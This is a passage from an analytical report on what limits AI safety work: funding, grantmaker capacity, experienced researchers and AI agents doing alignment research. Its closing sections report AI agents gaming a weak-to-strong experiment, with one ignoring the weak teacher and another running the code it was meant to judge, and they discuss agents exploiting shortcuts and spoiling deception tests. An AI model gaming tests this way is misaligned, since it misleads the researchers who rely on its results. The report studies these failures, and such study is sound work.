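More money would clearly buy more compute, but it is less certain to increase hiring. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Manifund, though it is raising money itself, also sees a lack of good opportunities for the donations widely expected from Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

The evidence shows that particular groups could use more money now, including some of the Alignment Project's 41 unsuccessful finalists, the projects that grantmaking.ai endorsed but could not afford to fund, and organisations looking for a second funder. It does not show that the whole field is short of money, because a funder with plenty of cash can still leave good proposals unfunded if nobody has time to read them. Showing that money is the binding constraint would require comparing what another $10 million achieves with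 what another grantmaker or experienced researcher achieves, and acceptance rates cannot provide that comparison.

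## The case that too few people can make grants

Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff, which matters to the whole field because more than half of outside funding comes through it. Its actions in 2026 support that claim for small grants, new organisations and unfamiliar groups, but much less for large grants to groups it already knows.

### What a grantmaker does

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes the job, drawing on two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. A grantmaker reads an application, investigates the plan and the people behind it, and writes a recommendation for someone more senior to approve. The grantmaker can also change the project, for example by asking for a budget that expands one part and cuts another, making the second half of the money conditional on milestones, or suggesting a hire.

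When a grant comes up for renewal, the funder already knows the group. The grantmaker checks what the group did with its last grant and how much more money it could use. Coefficient pays special attention to expanding its best-performing grantees.

To start a project that nobody has applied to run, a grantmaker decides which risks matter most, finds out who already works on them and looks for a gap. The grantmaker then outlines an organisation that could fill the gap and looks for someone to run it. If a founder agrees, the grantmaker helps to launch the organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, says dozens of such projects are needed, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors.

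This search takes the most staff time per dollar, because much of the work comes before there is anything to fund, some of it leads nowhere, and first grants tend to be small. Suppose a $4 million renewal takes 40 hours of staff time, while each attempt to start an organisation takes 120 hours and one attempt in three leads to a first grant of $1 million. Staff would then grant $100,000 per hour spent on renewals and about $2,800 per hour spent on new organisations.

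The extra hours may still be worth it, since a new organisation might never have existed without them. Hazell's example is MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. It was a student side project when Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, and it now takes around 100 people in each cohort. Coefficient's chief executive picked that example as a success, so it is a poor guide to how such grants usually turn out.

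### Muehlhauser's argument

In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. He argued that most of this money was held up because very few people could find and check opportunities. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient often finished hiring rounds with fewer recruits than it had planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

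By September Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, but it still made the same complaint.

Hazell guessed in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants full time, though he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If they handled all of the $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion that private funders expect to give in 2026, each would be responsible for an average of $23 million to $60 million. He also regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He thinks more grantmakers would also bring in more money, because donors give more readily when someone skilled can vet the projects.

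Both men had a reason to stress the shortage. Muehlhauser was recruiting, and Hazell was about to join Astralis, another funder. Hazell's account of the proposals is still the best direct evidence that the shortage does harm, since he worked on the team that received them.

The $30 million per recruit looks somewhat high. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, 43 of Coefficient's 119 grant staff work on AI teams. Dividing $1 billion among them gives about $23 million each, although they also advise other donors, whose money would raise the average. Also, if colleagues would have made half of a recruit's grants anyway, moving $30 million adds only $15 million.

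### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), was unconvinced. He had earlier asked Hazell what stopped charities like Coefficient from hiring some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. Hazell answered that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six years of work experience. Alexander replied that the job advertisements should then say so, because otherwise thousands of people put a lot of effort into applying to an organisation that says it desperately needs staff and then rejects them all.

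He was more puzzled by the idea of money sitting in an account. As a quick proof of concept, he named five organisations that he thought could each spend another $10 million in ways Coefficient should approve of: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study what AI models can do and how they misbehave; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

Alexander could not see how SFF could be useful while Coefficient was begging for grantmakers and those five organisations still lacked money. SFF takes on people who know the field but may lack six years' experience in AI safety, and they investigate for a month or two before moving millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it, and if it is hard, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

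Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell about experience. He said generalist jobs often suit people straight from university, and he named four colleagues who had moved a lot of money within 18 months of joining. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser added that Coefficient could hire only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers, so the shortage seems to be partly a shortage of managers.

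He then gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly might still be short of money:

1. The group wants other funders as well, and their money is scarcer than Coefficient's.
2. It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
3. It found new uses for money after its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
4. It is already in the queue for a renewal or expansion, but nobody is free to investigate it.

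Only the last two reasons are about a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more people at Coefficient would not help a group that falls below the standard, and it would not give a group a second funder unless the new staff advised other donors. Muehlhauser did not say how many funding gaps each reason explains. Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five organisations, most of them within the previous year, so the third reason may well apply to several.

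Muehlhauser replied that SFF's evaluators do easier work because they respond to applications, whereas his team would spend most of the staff time it hoped to gain on strategy and finding founders. Many SFF grantees were groups Coefficient already liked to fund, but he knew things about some of the others that made him doubt them.

Alexander's choice between "easy" and "harmful" leaves out quick grants that are worse than careful ones but better than nothing. Suppose a quick process achieves a fraction *q* of what a careful one would achieve with the same money, and waiting a year for the careful process loses a fraction *d* of the money's value. The quick grant is better when *q* is greater than 1 − *d*. If *q* is 0.5, the quick grant is better only when a year's delay loses more than half the money's value. If *q* is 0.9, it is better when the delay loses more than 10 percent.

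Coefficient Giving already knows a lot about the groups it has funded, so *q* should be high for them. It also says that money received today is worth more to organisations than money received in two years, which implies that *d* isn't small. For those groups, Alexander seems to be right, and a quick top-up is better than making them wait in the queue. For unfamiliar groups, Muehlhauser's caution makes more sense.

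Donors can sometimes use evaluations that others have already done. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its twelve evaluators recommended beyond what Jaan Tallinn was paying for, and any other donor could have started from that list.

### What Coefficient has done about it

Coefficient has given up things it values to save staff time. It closed a call for proposals on AI governance, partly to give staff more time to create new projects. In November 2026 its open calls covered training, events and new organisations, so an established alignment group with a new research idea had few ways to apply without being invited.

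Some of the shortage was due to procedure. After a project in the spring to speed up its grants, Coefficient cut several steps, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This helps to explain how Jacob Tsimerman's institute got its money approved in 12 days and Resolution in six weeks. But Tsimerman is a Fields medallist and Resolution is led by Geoffrey Irving, so they are not typical applicants, and their fast approvals show little about how long others wait. People who answer Coefficient's open calls may wait up to three months.

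Coefficient's giving has grown faster than its staff. It committed as much in August 2026 as in all of 2025, while its AI grant staff grew from roughly 30 in the summer to 43 in October. Larger grants account for much of the difference. In the two funds counted by the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the 232 grants for 2025 average about $1.8 million. The 88 listed for 2026, plus the three large grants missing from the database, average about $5.8 million. The database is incomplete, so the second average may change, but Coefficient also says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million this year.

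Investigating a $160 million grant takes longer than investigating a $160,000 one, but far less than a thousand times as long. A shortage of staff therefore limits the number of grants more than the total amount granted. A funder with too little staff time can still spend its budget by making larger grants to fewer groups, but small or unknown applicants lose out.

On 15 October 2026, five weeks after Coefficient said it was hiring aggressively, its careers page listed no open roles, though people could still send a general expression of interest. Coefficient may hire in batches, or it may have needed time to train the people who had just joined. Both explanations are reasonable, but they fit poorly with the claim that each missing grantmaker leaves $30 million unspent for a year. If that were true, a $1 million salary would be only about 3 percent of the money the person granted, and Coefficient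 should hardly ever stop recruiting.

The OpenAI Foundation may have a worse shortage of grantmakers. It has named only three people on its AI resilience team, which handles grants worth more than $130 million. By November it had not published a way to apply for AI safety money, but it was recruiting a programme officer for the safety of AI models.

### Letting part-time evaluators decide

Funders can also get more grants made without hiring full-time staff. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts two ways for a donor to give. The donor can give a foundation money and broad instructions and let its staff decide the details, or can ask several evaluators what each would do with every possible budget and then back the evaluators who are most persuasive. SFF and Lightcone Commons use the second method, known as the S-process.

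The S-process allocates a lot of money per hour of evaluation. The table uses an assumed 1,800 working hours a year for a full-time grantmaker and leaves out the staff who run SFF and Lightcone Commons.

| | Money, 2026 | Evaluators' time | Money moved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion | 43 people full time | about $13,000 |
| SFF main round, as planned | $63 million | 12 people, 30 hours each | about $175,000 |
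| SFF main round, at three times the planned hours | $63 million | 12 people, 90 hours each | about $58,000 |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | about $45 million | 15 people, at least 60 to 80 hours each | at most $38,000 to $50,000 |

Part of SFF's advantage comes from Coefficient, which has already investigated many of SFF's grantees. SFF's speed also has drawbacks, which became clear in 2026. The evaluators received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, so thirty hours of work would allow nine minutes for each. A recommender called Zach complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF asked for a first look at all of them in one hour, or about 18 seconds each. Zach thinks the real work took far more than 30 hours, and does not remember reading a single application in full.

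Zach's more serious complaint is that nobody at SFF is responsible for following a group from year to year. Most recommenders had never made grants before, had little training, and lacked information that professional grantmakers have. Even so, Zach guesses that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system would with the same budget. If that guess is right, SFF is well worth using when the money would otherwise go unspent, but careful investigation is better where a funder has the resources for it.

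Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company behind the process, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals. Over 30 hours, that is still only 36 minutes each. He also noted that SFF had approved more than $8 million in faster grants during April and May. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in four SFF rounds, agrees with Zach's specific criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) but has a better opinion of the process overall. He felt very short of time, but he would also have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money than the round had.

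Part-time evaluators did most of the ranking in the round, but a small permanent staff still had to make the hardest decisions. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC can refuse to handle a grant, most likely when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. SFC asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, after wrongly describing the panel as able to approve or veto them. Ashkie admitted that the process had also caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

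### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is meant to keep the S-process but drop the parts that waste evaluators' time. Funders and evaluators each list, in order, what they would pay for until their money ran out (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). A funder can list evaluators as well as projects, which lets people it trusts make some of its decisions. When two funders back the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while the other has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. They pay about $67,000 and $33,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

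Evaluators can stick to subjects they know, and no participant can block another's grant. That avoids SFF's arguments about vetoes, but it also lets one funder make a grant that most evaluators consider harmful.

Evaluators get 2 percent of the money they direct, though large funders pay less and the Long-Term Future Fund pays nothing. On $45 million, 2 percent is $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 evaluators. For 60 to 80 hours of work, that is $750 to $1,000 an hour, which should attract people who would never take a full-time job at a foundation. The fee also rewards evaluators for persuading funders, whether or not their grants turn out well.

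The first round was expected to total $15–25 million but grew to about $45 million, so finding money seems to have been easier than Habryka expected. He also hopes to switch to monthly rounds, which would cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

### Giving more people their own budgets

In regranting, each regrantor decides alone, without a committee. Manifund runs its regranting and the rest of its platform with about two full-time staff, and had funded around 167 projects in 2026 by November. SFF has a similar program, in which about 40 "speculators" each control $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants between rounds. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

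Lightcone Commons has added a kind of insurance for "direct grantors", who can fund projects straight away. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. The grantor loses the money only if the round's funders don't want the project, so a grantor with good judgement has more money for further grants. This works less well for unusual ideas that only the grantor believes in, though funding such ideas is among the best reasons for letting one person decide.

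Speed varies a great deal among these schemes.

| Funder or scheme | Typical size of grant | Stated or actual time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, rapid grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund at Manifund | $25,000 to $150,000 | about a week |
| BlueDot, career grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | first response within 21 days |
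| Transformative AI Fund | under $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | varies | about 2 months from the deadline |
| Coefficient, open calls | varies | up to 3 months |
| SFF main round | about $550,000 on average | about 5 months from the deadline |

A researcher whose salary runs out in six weeks can't wait for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). For larger organisations with a year of money in the bank, a delay of a few months matters less than whether the funder understands their work.

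### Block grants and the move to BlueDot

A large funder can also give another organisation a block of money to divide into smaller grants. This saves the large funder's time, but the other organisation may also have too little time to evaluate applicants. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, got $12 million from Coefficient for this purpose. On its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI says it can consider only researchers nominated by established experts, because its capacity to evaluate is limited. The page still uses Coefficient's old name, Open Philanthropy, so it may be out of date and FAR.AI may have more capacity now.

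Block grants work better when the recipient is set up to process applications. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career grants to BlueDot, with money to fund them. Coefficient had told applicants to expect a decision within six weeks, and BlueDot now takes 12 days on average. Coefficient might prefer not to do such work itself because small grants take a lot of staff time for the money they distribute. BlueDot made about 1,250 grants of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly six every working day. If a Coefficient grantmaker had spent one day on each, the work would have taken more than five years and distributed about $9 million.

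At six a day, BlueDot cannot examine most of them closely. That is sensible for grants averaging about $7,200, because a thorough investigation could cost as much as the grant. Larger grants that cover a year's salary need more care, and BlueDot has not published how well its recipients do. BlueDot also depends partly on Coefficient's money, so the transfer gives applicants a faster answer but not a more independent funder.

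BlueDot's expansion came as the Long-Term Future Fund, once the usual place to ask for a small grant, was closing. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total and about $43,000 on average. Its outgoing head explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its managers had other work that felt more valuable than making grants. He had also begun to limit himself to grants that the charity housing the fund could easily handle, because of the friction over grants to individuals and companies.

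He thinks the field's more common failure is overlooking important ideas that few people take seriously, and that a shortage of time to evaluate grants is not the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He argues that full-time grantmakers are badly placed to notice such ideas because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. The fund therefore relied mainly on people who did that work and made grants on the side.

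The fund's successor has taken the opposite approach. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises a full-time team because dedicated staff can answer applicants quickly and reliably. The two approaches can be combined, with full-time staff processing small applications and working researchers judging unusual ones. But the new fund has no track record for donors to assess yet. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says its evaluation of the old fund does not apply to the new one, because the team and scope have changed. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too, so small donors have lost two funds that would choose grants for them.

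### The same people in several places

Part-time schemes add hours of evaluation, but they add fewer new evaluators than it appears because some people work for several schemes. Caleb Parikh, who headed the Long-Term Future Fund, now advises its successor and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin runs that successor, also evaluates for Lightcone, and used to lead AI grants at Astralis. Mowshowitz and Alexander have worked for both SFF and Lightcone. If these people share a blind spot, the schemes will probably overlook the same applicants.

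Full-time funders recruit from one another as well. Hazell, an experienced grantmaker, left Coefficient for Astralis. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt had not named a successor, and some of its 2026 awards were late.

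## The case that experienced researchers and mentors are the limit

More grantmakers would do little for alignment research if they could not find enough people able to use the money well. The field has plenty of beginners, but funders and research groups say they lack people who can choose a worthwhile problem, lead a team and supervise others. Training such people takes years. Funders can offer them higher pay, and can now also pay for AI agents to do some of the research. Whether experienced people are the main limit depends on how far higher pay or AI agents can make up for the shortage.

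### From a first course to leading research

A newcomer usually takes an introductory course, then spends a few months in a fellowship with an experienced researcher as mentor, and then takes a junior post. Some eventually become research leads, who choose their own problems and supervise juniors. More than 20 research fellowship programs expected to admit a total of 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026.

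MATS publishes the most detailed figures of any of these programmes. In summer 2026 it matched about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. The table, based on MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, shows how it chose the fellows.

| Step, summer 2026 | People | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed a first screening by an AI model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 40% |
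| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

About one applicant in 17 received an offer. Competition has increased quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports only 878 applications three cohorts earlier.

MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and the program has recently accepted about 80 percent of those who applied. According to MATS, about 75 percent of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

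The fellowship therefore has the lowest acceptance rate, but it would be cheap to expand. Mentors ranked 63 people who received no offer. MATS gave each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, so taking all 63 would have cost about $1.7 million, plus housing, meals and staff.

MATS has no shortage of willing mentors either. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026, according to one of its leaders in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. For an earlier winter programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have 80 places. MATS chooses mentors partly by asking experts to judge their research directions, so it may have had good reasons to reject many of them, but it could probably still grow by accepting a few more.

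It is harder to increase the number of junior researchers who become research leads. A fellowship mentor supervises one project for 12 weeks, often while holding a job at a frontier lab, but a junior researcher needs someone to discuss problems with for years, in the same organisation or close to it. MATS's employment figures count everyone who works in the field, including people who will never lead research. The share of alumni who have co-founded an AI safety organisation is a better sign of how many become leaders. It is about 10 percent, or roughly 45 of the first 446 fellows. This is still a rough measure, because it includes founders who don't lead research and leaves out alumni who lead research without having founded an organisation.

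In its launch announcement, Resolution acknowledged that there are too few experienced researchers for founding teams, and that this limits how much money funders can use. It also admitted that it might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. The shortage extends to the labs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them.

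People disagree about whether the fellowships are producing future leaders. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic says that the typical MATS fellow has become worse with each recent cohort, and that half of them can't explain why AI might threaten human survival. The MATS leader replies that mentors' ratings and coding scores have risen. He says most fellows MATS places are "Iterators", people who are good at advancing an existing line of experiments, but he thinks the number who can connect ideas into new research directions has also grown. Both could be right, because a fellow can be an excellent programmer and still have little idea which alignment problems matter. A field short of research leads needs that judgment more than programming skill, and coding tests don't measure it.

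### Three years of growth with a fixed supply of mentors

Suppose outside groups have 100 research leads, and each can supervise three juniors. Juniors need three years of supervision, so a third of the 300 finish each year. One in four of those becomes a research lead at an outside group, and the rest take jobs at labs or leave the field. A lead costs $500,000 a year and a junior costs $300,000, including compute. The last column shows a budget that doubles every year.

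| Start of | Research leads | Juniors they can supervise | Annual cost, $ million | Budget, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 300 | 140 | 140 |
| Year 2 | 125 | 375 | 175 | 280 |
| Year 3 | 150 | 450 | 210 | 560 |
| Year 4 | 175 | 525 | 245 | 1,120 |

By year 4, the groups can spend less than a quarter of their budget. More money would not have helped, because everyone who finished training in the first three years had already started it when the money began to grow. The extra juniors hired at the start of year 2 can't supervise anyone until year 5.

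Small changes in the supply of leads have large effects. If labs hire away ten leads a year, the groups have 145 at the start of year 4 instead of 175. If the groups instead recruit 25 experienced scientists a year from other fields who can supervise straight away, they have 250 leads and room for 750 juniors. This is one reason to fund efforts such as Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which Coefficient Giving supports to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

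Giving each lead four juniors would create 100 more posts immediately, but a smaller share of the juniors might learn to lead, which would slow the groups' later growth.

The example leaves out people who teach themselves, and researchers from some fields of mathematics and computer science who need only a short introduction to alignment. Even so, the number of researchers has grown at a rate closer to the example's than to that of funding. *AI safety undervalues founders* estimates that the number of researchers working in AI safety grows by 25% a year, while applications from mentors grow by 50%. Over three years, those rates would nearly double the number of researchers and more than triple the number of would-be mentors. The post attributes the gap mainly to a lack of training programmes and of people to found them.

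### Looking for founders

Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to run them, so in September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, an open call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. The call states that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". It notes that aviation has accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors, and says that someone has to found the equivalents for AI.

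Tailwind looks for "philanthropic founders", people with an entrepreneur's drive who will work on problems that no customer pays to solve. It uses talent scouts, a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder, direct approaches, workshops and pitch days. The scouts and bounties may also ease Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers, because other people do some of the searching.

Coefficient thinks many people could do more good by starting their own projects, especially staff at frontier labs, who know how the newest models work and how labs make decisions. Some have also led teams. But a lab researcher who leaves to found an auditing group may have been supervising three junior researchers, who would then have to find a new supervisor or leave too.

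*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than people who build organisations, so potential founders do research instead. The post also criticises grantmakers for holding back young organisations in the belief that fast growth is risky. Its author runs a training programme and acknowledges that this is a conflict of interest and that the evidence is thin.

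Some employers get dozens of qualified applicants for research posts but five or fewer for programme manager, recruiter and chief of staff posts. If that is typical, the field may have a greater shortage of people who can run organisations than of researchers, at least below the senior level.

Several commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* doubt that encouraging more founders will help. One argues that a founder has nobody to defer to and often gets no clear sign of a bad decision, so founding an organisation suits people with experience in the field. This commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another asked whether Apollo Research had one when it started. Another objection is that companies learn from their customers whether their products are good, while AI safety non-profits learn mainly what funders, labs and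 fashionable colleagues like.

Recruiting can also backfire. One commenter spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping to recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, through workshops. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was to lead someone who had shown little interest in AI safety to quit an unrelated job and work on capabilities at OpenAI. A single case is weak evidence about the average effect, and the commenter guesses that the workshops did more good than harm overall.

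These objections weaken the case for urging junior people to start organisations. They are less damaging to Tailwind's interest in experienced lab staff, but that interest makes Tailwind more dependent on a small group of people whom Resolution and the labs also want to hire.

### Whether higher pay adds researchers or moves them

The simplest reply to the claim that people are the limit is that higher pay can attract experienced people, and Resolution already offers salaries up to $930,000.

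An outside group can match lab pay for a few leaders, but hardly for everyone. At about $1.85 million each in salary and stock, 60 researchers would cost $111 million a year. That is more than the firm part of Resolution's grant, before any spending on compute.

People also choose jobs for reasons other than pay. Resolution's founders chose independence partly because they may find that alignment is harder than the labs assume, and they think it is easier to say so loudly from outside. Pay may also matter less to some lab researchers after spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can sell their shares. Someone with several million dollars can afford a non-profit salary and may value an interesting problem or a good team more than another $200,000.

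Suppose better pay brings ten senior researchers to an outside group at $500,000 each, for a total of $5 million. Four come from other outside groups, three from lab safety teams, and three from capabilities work or universities. The group gains ten people and outside research as a whole gains six, but only three are new to alignment. Each researcher added to the field therefore costs about $1.7 million.

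That calculation treats a safety researcher as equally useful in a lab and outside it. But Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, argued in an interview with Reed (2026) that labs already employ so many safety researchers that one more adds less there than at a government body or non-profit. He thinks many of them should leave, though he says it would probably be bad if they all left for government at once. If each of the three lab researchers does twice as much good outside, their moves are together worth another one and a half researchers, and the price per added researcher falls to about $1.1 million.

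Irving was recruiting for Resolution at the time, so he had a stake in the argument. He had also acted on it, moving from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the UK's AI Security Institute before founding Resolution. His point about diminishing returns is plausible for researchers whose colleagues could take over their projects, but less so for those whose work needs access that outsiders can't get.

Most of Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, so it began largely by bringing together people who already worked on alignment. But one founder, Daniel Murfet, had earlier added to the field's supply of experienced researchers by giving up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus. The founders may also achieve more as a group. Resolution points out that if separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few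 years, they will have very few chances to build on each other's work.

Labs can add safety researchers more easily than outside groups because they can reassign some of their thousands of technical staff. OpenAI says the 77 percent rise in the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment came from both new hires and existing researchers who changed focus. The growth sped up after the Hugging Face hack in July. An outside group has no such staff to reassign, so it has to persuade people to change jobs.

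### What nine agents did for $18,000

The second reply is that funders no longer have to hire people to get research done. Wen and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by having nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on an alignment problem.

The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, imitates a future in which people have to train AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model stands in for the human, and a larger, stronger one for the smarter system. The weak model labels examples, for instance by picking the better of two chat replies, and gets some wrong. The strong model learns from these labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

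The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(score after weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (score after training on correct labels − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong model would score 80 percent with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents then recovered 97 percent in five days, working about 800 hours in total. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and could build on the human researchers' baseline code. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared results on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that scored them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22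 per agent-hour, which is about two weeks' pay at Resolution's $451,000 salary.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800, and the two people here were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. Even so, few outside groups could hire enough people to run 800 hours of experiments in five days.

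Anthropic chose a problem that suited automation unusually well. It had one objective score, which most alignment problems lack, so the agents could tell immediately whether an idea worked. The models were small enough that each training run took less than two hours, and there was no limit on how many answers the agents could submit.

The results also weakened further from the original task. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics questions and 47 percent on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, performance rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but note that the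 agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data.

Some agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and used the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

### From a test problem to everyday research

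In August, Anthropic reported a broader test in which agents trained models to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. Their methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not test and revise it, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. All 28 people in the wider comparison had at least a year's experience and a paper on the relevant problem. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that they may not represent the strongest researchers, and that researchers at frontier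 labs may have more time and resources to develop better ideas.

Agents also came close to matching Anthropic's production work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to fix a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of ordinary research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for serving models. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus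 agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

A survey asked OpenAI's researchers how much of their team they would trade for three months' use of their AI agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. This implies that six people with agents would be at least as useful as ten without. If an outside group got the same benefit, each researcher with agents would be worth about 1.7 without them, a far larger gain than most salary increases could achieve. However, the question was hypothetical, and OpenAI's researchers can use far more AI than most outsiders can afford.

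Resolution plans to rely heavily on agents for theory, where it thinks they can check more of their own work. A model can search for counterexamples to a conjecture, test it numerically and verify a proof, so researchers can reject a bad idea without relying on anyone's opinion. Experiments then test whether the theory describes real AI systems. By the time Resolution launched, an AI model had already disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

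Resolution expects to begin with people and coding agents gradually building up a large body of work together, since few alignment questions are as neatly stated as Erdős's problems. The theorems will describe simplified versions of AI systems, so a correct proof will still leave doubt about the real ones. Choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and Resolution thinks models are still worse at it than the best people. It wants leading researchers to make many of these choices and plans to train models on records of their decisions, though it isn't confident that this will work in time.

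### Judgement and supervision

Whether agents relieve the shortage of senior researchers depends on how long their work takes to check. Suppose a research lead has 15 hours a week for supervision. If agents produce 100 results a week and each takes half an hour to check, the lead can check 30 of them. Buying twice as many agents produces 200 results, but the lead can still check only 30, so the extra spending raises the number of unchecked results from 70 to 170.

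But if the problem has a trustworthy automatic score, the lead only needs to check the ten best results, which takes five hours. The lead can spend the other ten hours on two more projects of the same kind. For problems like the one in April's experiment, agents let one research lead do the work of several leads, once somebody has designed a test that the agents can't cheat.

Designing such tests takes experienced people. Wen and colleagues expect it to replace proposing and running experiments as the main limit on alignment research. They worked hard to remove shortcuts from their data, but the agents still found some. They also gave each agent a different starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

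The same lack of variety appeared in August, when 98 percent of the methods agents proposed to counter flattery used one published technique. A thousand copies of one model may therefore provide much less independence than a few teams with different assumptions, and independence is what makes outside research valuable.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect checking to become harder. It focuses on tasks that have no clear success criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Training rewards an agent for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the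 model being tested that the test is for deception, which could spoil the result.

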